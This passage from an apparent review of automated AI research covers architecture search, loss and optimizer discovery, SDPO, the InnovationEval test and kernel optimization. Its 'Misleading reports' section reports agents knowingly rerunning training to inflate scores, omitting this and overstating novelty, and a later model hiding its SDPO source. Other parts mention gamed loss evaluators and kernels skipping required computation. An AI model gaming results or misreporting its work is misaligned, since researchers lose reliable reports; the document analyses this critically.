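Speed is a bigger problem. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the five designs processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet during training and needed 42% to 99% more memory. They also processed prompts about half as fast. The table compares designs trained on the same amount of text. With the same training time instead, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have closed the gap. Better kernels might make the new designs faster, but their extra branches will always require some additional computation.

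The first version also claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. A design counted as successful if it beat a fixed baseline. Once a search has one good design, many of its variants will also beat the baseline, so the count can keep growing even when the best design hardly improves. About 78% of the successful designs produced after experiment 900 had parent designs produced before it. A scaling law for discovery would need to show how the best result improves with computation.

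With little human help after the setup, ASI-Arch found designs that probably learn slightly more from the same text. It did not show that these designs are better for the same amount of compute, so the comparison with AlphaGo was not justified.

### ASI-Evolve: the same architectures, plus data and reinforcement learning

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) generalized the ASI-Arch system and applied it to two more parts of AI development. Its architecture results are identical to ASI-Arch's to the last digit, so they do not count as a second confirmation. The two papers also give different amounts of training data for the largest models in these runs, 15 billion tokens in ASI-Arch and 100 billion in ASI-Evolve.

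The first new task was cleaning pretraining data. For each category of text, such as medicine or mathematics, the system looked at samples, wrote cleaning rules, tried them on 500 documents and rated 50 of the results. It settled on ordinary rules, such as removing leftover web code and duplicates, fixing punctuation, and protecting material that matters in the field. These rules reduced the data from 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. Models with 3 billion weights trained on the cleaned data averaged 44.13% on 18 tests, compared with 40.17% for those trained on the original data and 42.42% for those trained on DCLM, the best of the other public datasets in the comparison.

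Four multiple-choice tests account for 3.5 of the 3.96 points gained. On all four, the model trained on the original data was close to guessing. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, it scored 27.5%, and the new model scored 46.1%. Small models often score near chance on such tests until they learn to pick an option reliably, and then their scores jump. Part of the gain may therefore reflect this ability rather than more knowledge. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses a plausible continuation of a text, the score fell by 3 points.

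The second task was reinforcement learning for math problems. The human baseline was GRPO, in which a model writes a group of answers to each problem and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. In 300 rounds, the system found ten algorithms that beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion weights, and three of them also gave significant improvements on a model with 14 billion. The largest gain was from 67.5% to 80.0% on the AMC32 test. Scores on this test move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that it has 40 problems and that the gain was five of them. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the best algorithm raised the score from 82.0% to 85.6%.

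One of the new algorithms compares answers in pairs instead of comparing each answer with the group average. Each answer's advantage, meaning how strongly training reinforces it, is the average of tanh(R_A − R_B) over all other answers B in the group, where R is the reward. If every answer is either right or wrong, with reward 1 or 0, this average equals a constant times the difference between the answer's reward and the group average. In that case the pairwise comparison, though it looks new, changes only the scale of GRPO's advantage. Any larger difference must come from the algorithm's other changes, which limit the size of updates unevenly and randomly skip some of the most influential tokens.

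### Arranging known parts and writing new ones

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated two tasks that Genesys and ASI-Arch had combined. AIRA-Compose arranges known kinds of layers, and AIRA-Design writes new mechanisms. An "agent" here is a language model combined with a search strategy. For example, "Greedy Opus 4.5" is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with a greedy search.

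A network of 16 layers, each one of three kinds, has 3^16, or about 43 million, possible layouts. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to test layouts in networks with only millions of weights. Pepe and colleagues then scaled the best patterns up to networks with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This gave 14 architectures in two families. The AIRAformers are rearranged Transformers, and the AIRAhybrids mix Transformer layers with Mamba layers.

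At 1 billion weights, the best AIRAformer was 2.4% more accurate on practical tests than Llama 3.2, a standard Transformer from Meta, and the best AIRAhybrid was 3.8% more accurate. For comparison, ASI-Arch's best improvement over DeltaNet, 0.97 points, is a relative gain of 1.9%. Llama is an easy baseline for a hybrid because people had already found that mixing in Mamba layers can help, so some of the 3.8% probably comes simply from using a hybrid. Comparisons with other hybrids and with Composer, an earlier method of searching for such layouts, better show what the agents contributed.

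Pepe and colleagues make these comparisons in terms of scaling, meaning how quickly a design improves with more computation:

| Design | Compared with | Scales faster by |
|---|---|---|
| AIRAformer-C | Llama 3.2 | 54% |
| AIRAformer-C | Composer's best Transformer | 71% |
| AIRAhybrid-C | Nemotron-2, a hybrid from Nvidia | 23% |
| AIRAhybrid-C | Composer's best hybrid | 37% |

These percentages are not compute multipliers. If they refer to the exponent α in the curve relating loss to computation, a 54% increase might take α from 0.10, a value chosen only for illustration, to 0.154. Ten times the computation would then remove 30% of the avoidable loss instead of 21%, and the advantage would keep growing with scale. This would be worth much more than a fixed gain in accuracy. It is also much harder to establish, because small errors in the measured losses change the estimated slope of the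 curve, and frontier models have far more than 3 billion weights.

In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms for Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs. They came within 2.3% of the best human result on matching documents and within 2.6% on classifying text. The agents fell slightly short of human designs when they wrote a mechanism themselves, although they beat human designs when they arranged known parts. The tasks and baselines differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results fit the pattern in the other systems.

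The agents also worked on Karpathy's autoresearch task, where Greedy Opus 4.5 got the best score, 0.968 bits per byte. That is about 0.2% lower than the 0.9697 Karpathy reached in his own overnight session, and Pepe and colleagues count it as beating the published record.

It is worth checking the code behind such a score before relying on it. Autoresearch is a reduced version of nanochat, Karpathy's larger training program. According to nanochat's *loss evaluation* page, the evaluator computes bits per byte by adding up the per-token losses that the network itself returns. If autoresearch works the same way, an agent that can rewrite the network can also change how its loss is calculated. For example, the agent might switch to focal loss, which multiplies each token's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. With γ = 1, a token with p = 0.5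 would count half as much, so the score would fall even if the predictions were no better. This could happen by accident, because changing the training loss is a legitimate experiment. A safer evaluator takes the network's raw predictions and computes the cross-entropy itself.

### Language models first, older methods second

Li's experiments with greedy search left open whether a language model alone is enough when good designs require unusual combinations. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, provide a test. Their system, AgentNAS, works in three phases:

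1. A language model proposes up to eight networks at a time, sees their results and tries again, for at most 160 evaluations.
2. It divides the best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each.
3. A conventional evolutionary search looks for the best combination, again with at most 160 evaluations.

The second phase uses a fixed set of options, as older architecture search did, but the language model writes the set for each task. An early version had a slot for every operation, which gave about 10^90 possible combinations, far too many to search, so the slots now hold whole modules.

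Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 tasks, including image classification, heart signals and predicting the outcomes of chess games. It beat all published baselines on 11 tasks. The language model's best design before the evolutionary search did so on 10. The search improved on that design on 15 tasks, though often only slightly. The largest improvement was on images projected onto a sphere, where the error fell from 45.1% to 38.7%, compared with 67.4% for an expert's design.

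The third phase also used extra training runs, so some improvement was to be expected. But in further tests on six of the tasks, the language model improved quickly and leveled off, and then switching to the evolutionary search brought more gains. This fits Li's explanation that a language model's proposals cluster around what usually works. It suggests that greedy proposals from a language model are useful early in an architecture search but are not enough on their own.

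Memorization is also less of a concern here than in the 2023 searches. For seven tasks the model was not told what the data represented, and it identified the subject of only one. The main weaknesses are that the headline results come from a single run per task and that every network was small enough to fit on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. None was a language model of useful size, so the results are more relevant to how to run a search than to what architecture will succeed the Transformer.

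### How much is new

Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace each component of ASI-Arch's designs to its source. In the 105 successful designs, 48.6% of the components came from the human papers, 44.8% came from the system's analysis of its own experiments, and 6.6% were original, compared with 10.4% in the other designs.

All five final designs keep DeltaNet's memory and add other paths beside it, such as one that mixes only the last few tokens and one that copies the input forward. A gate, a small learned function, sets how much each path contributes. In PathGateFusionNet, the gate first divides the signal between copying and context, then divides the context among short-range, long-range and memory paths. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path its own gate, so the paths do not compete. HierGateNet sets a minimum share for each path to keep any of them from falling out of use during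 training. The designs are new in how they combine and stabilize gates, parallel paths and short-range mixing, all of which were already well known.

Some of this knowledge carries over to other networks. When the system summarized its findings as design rules and applied them to three other efficient architectures with 340 million weights, average accuracy rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. GLA had started more than two points behind the others, so its gain mostly brought it up to their level. The rules look like sound engineering advice that had not yet been applied to every design.

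The other systems also mostly recombined known parts. AIRA-Compose does so by definition, Genesys edits existing blocks with ideas from the literature, and AgentNAS swaps modules. Only AIRA-Design was meant mainly to find new mechanisms. People also recombine known parts. Gated DeltaNet, for example, combines DeltaNet's correction with Mamba2's fading. None of these searches has met the harder standard of producing an operation that leads to a new family of designs, as attention did. They are unlikely to, because a search that starts from a refined design and keeps only immediate improvements will discard a new mechanism that needs months of tuning before it works well.

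No leading laboratory has said that its models use an architecture from one of these searches, although laboratories now reveal little about their architectures. Developers have adopted human designs from the same field. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an open model from September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in most of its layers, even though it had the lowest average accuracy of the eight designs in ASI-Arch's comparison.

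## Designing loss functions, optimizers and post-training methods

A new loss function can be a single line of mathematics, and a new optimizer can be ten lines of code. A language model can write either in seconds, and a quick test catches candidates that crash. Measuring how well a candidate works takes a full training run, and the result is often harder to interpret than for an architecture. An architecture search can rank its candidates by validation loss because they all minimize the same quantity. Candidate loss functions each minimize something different, so the searcher has to compare the trained models' scores on a task. Optimizers can be compared by validation loss, but each has its own best step size, and one that is fast early on may end up behind.

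Testing post-training methods on small models is also risky, because the ranking can change with model size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) compared eight post-training algorithms on models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At 1.5 billion weights, a form of reinforcement learning did best on grade-school math problems, with 58.0%. At 7 billion, SimPO did best, with 85.8%, but it had done worst at 1.5 billion, so a search on the smaller model would have discarded it.

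Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDISCOVER*, describe two more difficulties with evolving reinforcement learning algorithms. Changing several parts of an algorithm at once can stop it from learning, but changing one part at a time misses parts that only work together. An algorithm's score also varies with the random seed. Their search therefore begins with edits to single parts and moves on to joint edits. It also trains candidates in stages and repeats evaluations, so that it can try many ideas without relying on one lucky run.

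### DiscoPOP: a new loss for learning from preferences

One kind of post-training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a rater has marked one as better. The standard loss for this is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It compares the model π with a frozen copy of itself from before this training, π_ref. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, let

ρ = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

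At the start ρ is zero, and it grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. DPO minimizes

L_DPO = log(1 + exp(−βρ)),

where β sets how strongly the loss reacts to ρ.

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to replace this formula. They showed it several known losses with their scores, and it returned a new one as code. If the code passed a few unit tests, they used it to fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights and reported the result back to GPT-4. The score came from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten. After about 100 candidates, each with its own training run, they singled out a loss that they named DiscoPOP:

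L = (1 − w) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w · exp(−βρ), with w = σ(βρ / 0.05).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. When the model has moved toward the rejected answer, w is close to 0 and the loss is close to ordinary DPO, but as the model moves well toward the preferred answer, w approaches 1 and the loss approaches the exponential. The exponential is 1 + exp(−βρ) times as steep as DPO's loss, so training pushes up to twice as hard as DPO does on pairs that the model already gets right.

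The loss has a bump between these two regions. Differentiating the formula with β = 0.05, the value used in the search, shows that the loss rises as ρ goes from about −2.4 to 1.4. That range includes the starting point, and inside it training pushes the model toward the rejected answer. A person deriving a loss from theory would be unlikely to choose this shape. Lu and colleagues noticed it and suggest that it might help by adding some randomness.

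The bump probably also explains why DiscoPOP fails when β is very low or high. The loss depends only on the product βρ, so with β = 0.01 the bad range of ρ stretches from about −12 to 7 and is harder to leave. In a test where the model had to write positive movie reviews, it got stuck on mostly negative ones when trained with β = 0.01. With β at 2.5 or above, the bump is narrow and very steep, and training collapsed. With β between 0.025 and 0.1, DiscoPOP did better than DPO on this test.

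The table compares DPO with three losses from the search. It also includes the official release of a model trained with the same DPO recipe. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4's own, and the adjusted column corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The last column is the percentage of summaries that the judge preferred to human ones.

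| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | – |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 |

DiscoPOP's headline gain is a rise from 11.23% to 13.21% on AlpacaEval. If the two errors are independent, the difference is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. On MT-Bench, DiscoPOP beat DPO by 0.028 points, while the two DPO models differed from each other by 0.078. When scores are adjusted for length, the official DPO model almost ties with DiscoPOP, and on summaries plain DPO did slightly better.

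The search score also predicted results on the other tests poorly. DBAQL had the highest MT-Bench score but did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. DiscoPOP ranked only sixth on MT-Bench among the seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues list. They picked it for its results on the other tests and its unusual form, so those tests had become part of the selection. DiscoPOP showed in 2024 that a language model can write a working loss function of a kind people had not tried, but it is much weaker evidence that the new loss is better than DPO.

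Searching on a problem that takes less compute would allow more candidates and more repeats. In a small trial on image classification, Lu and colleagues found losses using training runs of five passes through the data, and the best three still beat the standard loss in runs of 100 passes. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) tunes a preference loss on simulated control problems, then transfers it to a language model.

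### OPTScientist: optimizers in a restricted language

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. It uses the second to even out the step sizes, so that weights with small gradients still move. Muon, a newer human design, keeps only one average and treats each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix of gradients often has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Muon's polar operation gives them all the same strength, so the strong ones don't dominate the step.

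Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, searched for something better than Muon. A language model that writes arbitrary Python often produces optimizers that are invalid or hard to interpret, so theirs writes in a small language made only for optimizers. A program in it looks roughly like this:

```
kind    = matrix
state m = 0.95 * m + 0.05 * grad   # running average
u       = polar(row_norm(m))       # even out rows, then directions
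update  = u
```

A compiler checks every program before training. It rejects, for example, matrix operations on non-matrices and updates with the wrong shape. The language can express AdamW, Muon and mixtures of known optimizers.

Four agents share the work. A Theorist proposes a hypothesis from earlier results, a Designer writes several programs that test it, an Engineer compiles the programs and trains models with them, and a Reviewer scores them for performance, novelty, memory use and other qualities. Candidates that do well are then tried on larger models. If the search keeps failing in the same way, the Reviewer can ask for a new building block, such as a smooth mixture of two updates. The block must expand into existing operations so that the compiler can still check it.

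The resulting optimizer, RS-MR, changes Muon in three ways. It scales the rows of the matrix to equal size before the polar operation, and it divides the step by a damping factor. It also splits the matrix into blocks and multiplies each block's update by two gates between 0 and 1, which are high when the proposed direction agrees with recent gradients and with the current one. Blocks whose gradients keep changing direction therefore move less. The damping is almost the same as using a slightly smaller step size, because its formula keeps the factor between 1.15 and 1.3.

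For the final test, Li, Feng and colleagues trained a nanochat model with 1.1 billion weights for 3,000 steps with each of 16 optimizers. RS-MR and the other optimizers updated only the weight matrices, and AdamW updated the rest of the network.

| Optimizer | Validation loss (bits per byte) | Optimizer memory |
|---|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.7984 | 1,913 MB |
| Muon | 0.8029 | 1,906 MB |
| AdamW | 0.8984 | 3,812 MB |
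| Lion | 0.9201 | 1,906 MB |

RS-MR's loss is 11.1% below AdamW's, but Muon alone achieves 95% of that reduction. RS-MR's loss is 0.57% below Muon's, which on the example curve from the first section is about the improvement that 8% more computation would give. Any extra time the gates need per step would reduce this gain. The table includes Lion as a predecessor because an automatic search without language models found it in 2023.

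RS-MR was ahead of Muon at every checkpoint from step 250 on, but all the checkpoints come from the same run, and the main comparison does not include repeated runs. Li, Feng and colleagues chose RS-MR because it did best in the long training runs, so its lead probably includes some luck. They do not describe tuning the step size separately for each optimizer. This could matter because the damping and both gates shrink RS-MR's steps, and Muon might have gained from smaller steps too.

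The AdamW result looks too poor to be a fair baseline. On the same example curve, AdamW would need about five times as much computation to match Muon, a larger gap than one would expect if both were well tuned. A stricter test would let each optimizer's supporters tune it themselves, as in the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in fast training. Until such a test is run, RS-MR is a plausible small improvement on Muon at one model size.

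### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

In reinforcement learning for language models, a search can change the loss, the estimate of how good each answer was, and the limits on each update. ASI-Evolve and POISE, a system described in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), both search for improvements to these. Every such search has a best candidate, but it is hard to know how much better a good researcher would have done. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, addressed this by asking agents to match a method that people had already found.

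*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. It addresses a weakness of GRPO, the algorithm that ASI-Evolve tried to improve. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so if a long program fails because of one wrong character, training discourages all of it. If every answer in a group fails, none is better than average, so all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

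Yet the computer that runs the program usually returns more than a pass or a fail, such as an error message with a line number. SDPO uses this text:

1. The model writes an answer y to a question x.
2. The environment returns feedback f, such as an error message. If another attempt at the question succeeded, f includes that solution.
3. The same model reads x and f and computes how likely each token of its old answer now is. It does not write a new answer.
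4. Training moves the model's original probabilities toward these better-informed ones.

In one example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n and was then told to leave out n. Adding this feedback to the prompt changed the model's probabilities mainly in the part of the code that sets the end of the range.

The model with the feedback acts as the teacher, and the model without it as the student. The loss adds up the distance between their predictions at every token t:

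L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and y_<t is the answer up to that token. Gradients flow only through the student, because otherwise the teacher could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. The advantage of a token becomes

A_t = log [ π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t) ].

For example, if the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the token's advantage is log(0.1/0.6) = −1.8. If the feedback does not change the probability, the advantage is zero.

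On 131 recent programming-contest problems, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, from 27.9% to 48.8%. An improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%, which SDPO matched with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on four sciences and a tool-use task without error messages, using only successful attempts as feedback. SDPO averaged 70.2% on these tasks and GRPO averaged 66.6%. Chemistry accounts for about nine tenths of that gain, and SDPO did worse than GRPO in biology on both models they tried.

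A search could easily have missed SDPO, because someone testing it on a small model or without a stable teacher would probably have given up on it. In the paper's experiments with the method's simplest form, which uses the current model as the teacher, training eventually diverged. The best accuracy before that was 36.1%, well below GRPO's. SDPO works if the teacher changes slowly or not at all. It also needs a model that can make sense of the feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

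*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that training objectives of SDPO's type can settle on a model strictly worse than the best one available, and proposes a different loss.

### InnovationEval: looking for a method as good as SDPO

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the test, which Epoch AI calls InnovationEval. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing baseline and asked each for a new post-training method that would beat it. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

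Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars. Hübotter and colleagues' runs on science questions each took about six hours on four chips, or 24 GPU-hours. At that rate, an agent could do about 125 runs, or test about 40 ideas with three runs each. That is enough to explore, but not to try every idea at several settings.

Sol was the only one of the two to improve on the baseline, and it seems to have done so by copying existing methods it had access to. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. SDPO led GRPO by 7.6 points on the programming problems, and 15% of that lead would be 1.1 points, or one or two problems out of 131.

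Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

### Misleading reports

Both agents nevertheless reported success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. This can make a useless method look good, since the best of ten runs that differ only by chance will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The agents' transcripts show that both knew the repeats would inflate their scores and ran them anyway. Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Its final write-up mentioned them briefly, for some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up left them out.

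The agent also overstated in its write-ups how new the methods were. It explained at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where its own reasoning showed that it had started from that work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. They think the reruns were probably reward hacking, but leave open how much was deliberate and how much was confusion.

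A failed search wastes GPU time, and if the agent writes a convincing report about it, a researcher also has to spend time going through the logs. Other agents have this problem too. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an audit of 117 papers written by agents, found fabricated results and experiments too small to support their conclusions, at rates that varied widely between agents. It also warns against relying on an automated reviewer alone. A reviewer needs the code and the records of every run, including those the agent did not report.

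### Models that knew the method

While Epoch AI was finishing the write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Testing them could still show whether they could make the idea work, but no longer whether they would have come up with it themselves.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO or any other source in its report, although it had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO." Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and dropped it. It then presented a different change, which had little effect on the score, as its main contribution. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts did as well as the original.

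They conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. Fable 5.1's attempt fits this well. SDPO does worse than GRPO if the teacher is unstable, so early negative results are weak evidence about whether the method works. A researcher who believed in the idea would look for the fault, but Fable 5.1 moved on, as an agent would if it judged ideas by their first few runs.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computation to work on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the results, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to the trade publication Research & Development World. One author called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand."

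Agents do better when the task is to get the most out of known methods than when they must invent new ones. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system for PostTrainBench, a benchmark of automated post-training. The system first collects possible strategies from the literature, so that the agent does not commit to its first idea, and then changes one component at a time to see what each contributes. It scored 39.02, compared with 31.70 for Claude Code using the same language model and 36.23 for OpenAI's Codex using GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore fairly competitive on this task, though it had fallen far short of SDPO.

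### What a single target can show

InnovationEval has an advantage over tests that only require a better score, because SDPO shows that a large gain was possible. The agents' small gains therefore cannot be explained by a baseline with no room for improvement. InnovationEval also evaluates the whole project, including the honesty of the report.

But SDPO is a single, unusually successful method. Many researchers were working on post-training at the time, and Epoch AI chose its target from the minority of their ideas that led to a gain of this size. No human team had to find a comparable method from the same starting code with 3,000 GPU-hours, and most would probably have failed. The result therefore shows that these agents could not reliably produce a strong research result on demand. It does not show that they are worse than a typical researcher, or how often they would succeed on other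 problems. Each model made so few attempts that even the difference between Sol and Fable 5 could be luck.

The test also becomes less useful over time because newer models may have been trained on the paper. Repeating it with current models requires a method published after their training data ends. Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat the evaluation, and say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists no second round among its publications from November and early December 2026. The closest listed work is a November test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's own work tasks, in which none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

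## Writing faster kernels

Testing a new kernel doesn't require a training run, so a search can try hundreds of candidates in a day. Google, Meta and Anthropic all report using language models to write kernels for their own systems. These quick tests have also produced some very large false speedups, because some kernels ran fast by skipping required computation.

### Why moving data often takes longer than arithmetic

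An AI chip keeps most of its data in a large main memory, and its arithmetic units can hold only a little at a time. A kernel loads numbers from main memory, computes with them and writes the results back. Nvidia's H200 chip can move about 4.8 trillion bytes per second to and from main memory and perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It can therefore perform about 200 operations in the time it takes to move one byte.

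For each number, `relu` reads two bytes, does one operation and writes two bytes. It does only a quarter of an operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but needs to move only about 6n² bytes, or n/3 operations per byte. For n = 4,096 this is about 1,400, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. Engineers call `relu` memory-bound and a large matrix multiplication compute-bound.

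A memory-bound operation runs faster if it makes fewer trips to memory. Fusion reduces those trips by having a single kernel do several operations before writing anything back. Tiling reduces them by working on blocks small enough for the chip's fast local memory. FlashAttention, a human design from 2022, uses both for attention and never writes out the full table of scores between tokens. *AutoKernel* (2026) puts its speedup at 2 to 4 times. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that tiling shifts the bottleneck in attention from memory to arithmetic, and that further gains then require detailed knowledge of the chip.

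Running a candidate kernel takes seconds, though compiling it can take longer. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that compiling takes at least a minute. Their full search for one kernel cost about $5 in model fees and took less than two hours on four GPUs, or under 8 GPU-hours. By comparison, ASI-Arch used 5.6 GPU-hours on each candidate architecture.

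### AlphaEvolve at Google

The best tile size for a large matrix multiplication kernel depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it, and Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve this rule for a kernel used in training Gemini. The search timed each candidate rule on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, using half of a collection of matrix shapes from real workloads. Google DeepMind tested the result on the other half. Tile size does not change the mathematical operation, so the search could not gain speed by computing something else.

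According to *AlphaEvolve*, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The engineering took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. The evidence is strong compared with other kernel results because experts had tuned the baseline rule, the test used different shapes from the search, and Google put the new rule into production.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%. It edited low-level instructions that a compiler had already optimized and that engineers rarely change. Google DeepMind did not say how much faster a whole model became.

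In May 2026 Google DeepMind published an update on *AlphaEvolve*, which had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and the software company Schrödinger used it to speed up its models of the forces between atoms about fourfold. These gains are much larger than the 1% reduction in Gemini's training time, probably because the original code was less well tuned. The update gives no new figure for Gemini.

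By July, AlphaEvolve was generally available to Google's customers. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer who doubts that the method will work for ordinary business software, where success is harder to measure than in kernel optimization.

### From one kernel to a whole training run

The 23% and the 1% together reveal how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took. If a kernel takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by

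saving = f · (1 − 1/s).

A 23% speedup (s = 1.23) cuts the kernel's own time by 1 − 1/1.23 = 18.7%. For this to cut the total time by 1%, the kernel's share of the total, f, must be 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. Google DeepMind presumably rounded the saving to a whole percent, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%.

The table shows how much of the total time a search would save for kernels with different shares.

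| Kernel's share of total time | 1.23 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 45% | 50% |

Even an infinitely fast version of Google's kernel would have saved only about 5.3%. The actual saving of 1% is a compute multiplier of 1.01, or about three days of progress at the rate of 3x per year given in the first section. But it would still save $5 million on a $500 million training run.

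A search that aims to speed up training should begin with the kernels that take the most time. AutoKernel does this by first profiling the whole model and ranking its kernels by their share of the running time. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) applies the same idea in a benchmark that weights each kernel by its share of the running time in a real production system.

The kernels that take the most time are usually the ones people have tuned most. Chen, Ye and colleagues, at Nvidia, let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work on attention for seven days without help. It tried more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in cuDNN, Nvidia's library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. On shorter inputs without a causal mask, which hides later tokens, the difference was within measurement noise. In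 its best setting, the kernel ran at about three quarters of the chip's theoretical peak, so no later version can be more than about 1.35 times as fast there.

The agent had tuned the kernel on the same input sizes that the researchers used for the final comparison, which may have slightly inflated the results. But the agent needed only 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to another form of attention, where it was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN. On Gated DeltaNet, which has had far less tuning than ordinary attention, the agent's kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source one. This matters for architecture search because a new design starts with no tuned kernels. Agents might be able to recover some of the speed that ASI-Arch's designs lost.

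### KernelEvolve and kernels for new chips

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system Meta uses for the models that choose which ads to show. Meta often has more than 1,500 of these models, running on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips. A kernel for one chip usually does not work well on another, and each version takes an expert two to eight weeks to write.

KernelEvolve searches a tree of programs and scores each one by its speedup over the compiled version in PyTorch, the standard Python library for writing neural networks. A program with wrong output scores zero. Language models have seen little or no code for Meta's private chips, so the system looks up the relevant hardware documentation and adds it to the prompt.

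KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for 160 common operations on each of three kinds of chip, 480 combinations in all. In production, the kernels were 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch baselines, and development took hours instead of weeks. The 17-fold gain was on an MTIA chip, where the baseline had probably received less tuning than Nvidia's libraries. A 4.6-fold gain on "vanilla" attention may partly repeat what FlashAttention already achieves. The range therefore reflects the weakness of some baselines more than the speedup of Meta's models.

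A small kernel can also determine whether a model can run on a chip at all, a benefit that the part-to-whole formula doesn't account for. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one step of preparing the data, Meta has to run that step on separate servers. For one model, 99% of requests had delays under 61 milliseconds without the extra servers and under 97 milliseconds with them.

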